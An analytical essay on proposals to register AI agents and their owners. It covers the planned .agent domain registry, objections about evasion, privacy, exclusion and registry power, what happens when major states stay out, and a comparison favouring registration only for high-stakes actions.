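The Agent Community Foundation wants to run a registry for agents under a new internet suffix, .agent. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, decides who operates each suffix. The foundation would verify the owners of agents that use .agent names and hold them to rules on transparency and liability. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair and an adviser to the foundation, explains the plan in a 2026 post, *A critical and timely question*. She would also require owners to carry liability insurance, because she trusts the judgement of an insurer with money at risk.

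How much a suffix reveals about a name's owner depends on the operator's rules. A .edu name identifies its owner as an educational institution because only those institutions can get one. Anyone who pays can get a .org name, even though many people associate the suffix with charities. If the operator of .agent accepted everyone, the wholesaler would learn almost nothing from the suffix.

The foundation planned to apply as a community organisation, which would let it avoid an auction it could not afford to win. Applications were due on 12 August 2026, and Dyson hoped for a decision in 2027. The application alone costs at least $500,000. The foundation's supporters include Hugging Face, Oracle and Alibaba Cloud, but when Dyson wrote, OpenAI and the other best-known AI companies had not signed on. The software company Vercel and the cryptocurrency company Unstoppable Domains were possible rivals.

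An agent can send an email or make a purchase without a .agent name, so the registry would matter only if others started to expect agents to have one. It could still be useful for agents sold to individuals and small businesses, though it wouldn't cover outsiders, a limit Hadfield sees in all private schemes.

### Who would escape, and who would bear the burden

The most obvious objection is that bad actors won't register, and Cowen and Pearson largely concede this. An agent could run on private hardware, steal a credential or find a provider that ignores the rules, so their system would mostly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. Chan and colleagues add that people could lend their IDs, or use them to buy things for others, much as some adults buy alcohol for minors.

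Broughel replies that every regulatory system has this problem. Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who owns each account, yet criminals still use false identities and shell companies. Governments keep the rules anyway, and Broughel thinks a registration system should be judged the same way, by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. Cowen and Pearson argue that registration can be worthwhile if it makes operating outside the system more expensive.

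The two sides therefore disagree more about how damaging the concession is than about the facts. The bank comparison shows that governments tolerate imperfect rules, but not that those rules prevent enough crime to justify their cost, and Broughel gives no figures. He also accepts that if agents with no traceable owner became common, they would mostly be out of reach.

A better test is what a particular cheat needs from honest companies. Someone who steals 600 lamps needs a delivery firm, a warehouse and eventually a way to spend the proceeds, so a check could stop the fraud at several points. Someone who posts abuse on small forums may need only a computer and an internet connection. The case for registration is therefore fairly strong for the lamp thief and weak for the forum abuser.

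Privacy is a more serious objection, because the burden falls on people who comply. A company that tracked an agent's ID across websites could use the results to influence the agent or its user. Chan and colleagues also fear that services will rank users by how risky their agents appear. If the data reflected an unrelated difference between groups, services could turn away honest users for no good reason. Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers would limit tracking by businesses but not by the registry. The registry should therefore keep as little information as possible and release names only under clear legal rules.

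People who run their own agents could be shut out, or feel forced to rent one from a large company. The automated service that Chan and colleagues suggest would make a basic ID cheap. Bond and insurance requirements are harder for home users to meet, since a student can't readily post the same security as a bank. Lower spending limits would be fairer than a uniform bond.

Whoever controls the registry also gains power over everyone in it. A government could cancel the registration of an agent that worked for a newspaper it disliked. Broughel recalls Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department began in 2013 and ended in 2017. The department pressed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers. Broughel objects to the use of informal pressure against lawful businesses, but he considers the same method legitimate if a public law directs it at conduct nobody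 defends.

A public law is necessary but may not be enough, because an agent's business could collapse before a court heard the case. The ITU's procedure is a useful model. The ITU asks for an explanation before cancelling an entry and allows an appeal. An agent registry would need an exception for emergencies, so that it could immediately suspend an agent that was stealing money and then hold a hearing within days.

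Balazs Nemethi, who founded the Agent Community Foundation, warns that a commercial owner of the .agent domain could set prices and decide which agents people find. Having several registries would reduce any one company's power, but each business would have to decide which ones to trust. The registries would also need a shared technical format, or a small shop might accept only the largest one.

Finally, checking agents costs money. Hadfield and colleagues cite Cloudflare's July 2026 report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700 per cent. Software can check a signature almost instantly, so most of the expense would come from verifying owners and correcting mistakes. Suppose ten million owners apply, each check costs €2 and the registry wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand. The initial checks would cost a modest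 €20 million, but staff would also have to handle 10,000 honest applicants who were wrongly rejected.

### If a major state stays out

The UN register has continued despite the absence of important states. China launched its first satellite in 1970 but submitted nothing to the UN until 1990. It later registered most of its older launches and had registered 733 objects by June 2024. Other states have joined late or never taken part. In the meantime, trackers could see most of the unregistered satellites, and the launches were hard to hide.

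The absence of the largest participant would be much worse. By June 2024, the United States had registered 9,621 of the roughly 16,500 objects registered with the UN. If it had never filed, the register would have been missing more than half of its entries. Similarly, a few companies supply the models behind many agents. An agent registry might therefore manage without several small countries, but it would lose much of its value without the United States or China.

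Agents from a state that stayed out would also be harder to deal with than its satellites. They could reach customers everywhere over the internet, and no public catalogue would show where they had gone. Owners elsewhere might move their registrations to the country with the weakest rules. Companies already choose which country to file through for satellites, as SpaceX did with Tonga. Cowen and Pearson expect that capable agents could compare jurisdictions faster than any team of lawyers.

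Countries inside the system could still protect their own markets. If the Netherlands required its suppliers to check agents, an American firm that wanted to use an agent to buy lamps in Rotterdam would have to register it with a registry the Dutch accepted, even if American law did not require it. The EU's proposed register of space operators works the same way, and the Dutch rule would probably provoke the same complaints of discrimination. The rule would also affect only agents that try to do business with Dutch companies. If an agent attacked a Dutch computer, investigators would need help from the state where it runs, which might have little interest in helping.

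### Universal, limited or no registration

| | Every agent | High-stakes actions only | No registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs an entry | Everyone who runs an agent | Owners whose agents make large payments or contact strangers | Nobody |
| How the wholesaler handles a €9,000 order | Looks up the buyer | Looks up the buyer | Asks for payment first |
| Who bears most of the burden | Private users and small firms | Banks, telephone companies and businesses that use agents | Sellers and victims |
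| Main weakness | Many honest people will fail to comply | Cheats can try to stay below the limits | A stranger whom an agent harms may have nobody to sue |

A business can protect itself in other ways, which strengthens the case against registration. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that the ordinary design of software already addresses several of the problems people expect from AI agents. In a client-server system, one program makes a request and another grants or refuses it, whatever the purpose of the request. The wholesaler could set its website to release lamps for shipping only after the payment clears. That would prevent the loss in Rotterdam more reliably than a registry, though some honest customers would buy elsewhere to get credit.

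Advance payment doesn't help the victim of a fraudulent phone call, who never set the terms of the exchange. An ID requirement at the telephone company could prevent some of these calls and make others traceable. A person can't negotiate with every stranger's agent, so it makes sense for the companies that connect them to check ID.

Universal registration would in theory cover more of these cases, but millions of people would have to register agents that only sort their email or rename their photographs. Many would forget, so a missing entry would be weak evidence of cheating. Compliance is likely to be higher if the rule applies only to activities where people already expect some paperwork, such as opening a business account.

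Registration for high-stakes actions is therefore the best of the three, provided the limits apply to an owner's total activity. Otherwise, a fraudster could divide the work among a hundred agents and stay below every threshold. The rule would still miss break-ins, which can do great harm without a payment or a telephone call. Those need better security and monitoring.

A bank could run the first of the limited experiments that Chan and colleagues recommend. For a year, it could require IDs for large payments made by agents, then report how many disputes it traced to an owner, how many honest customers it turned away and how often fraudsters used someone else's ID. If the bank could have traced nearly all of those owners through its existing account records, it would have little reason to keep the requirement.
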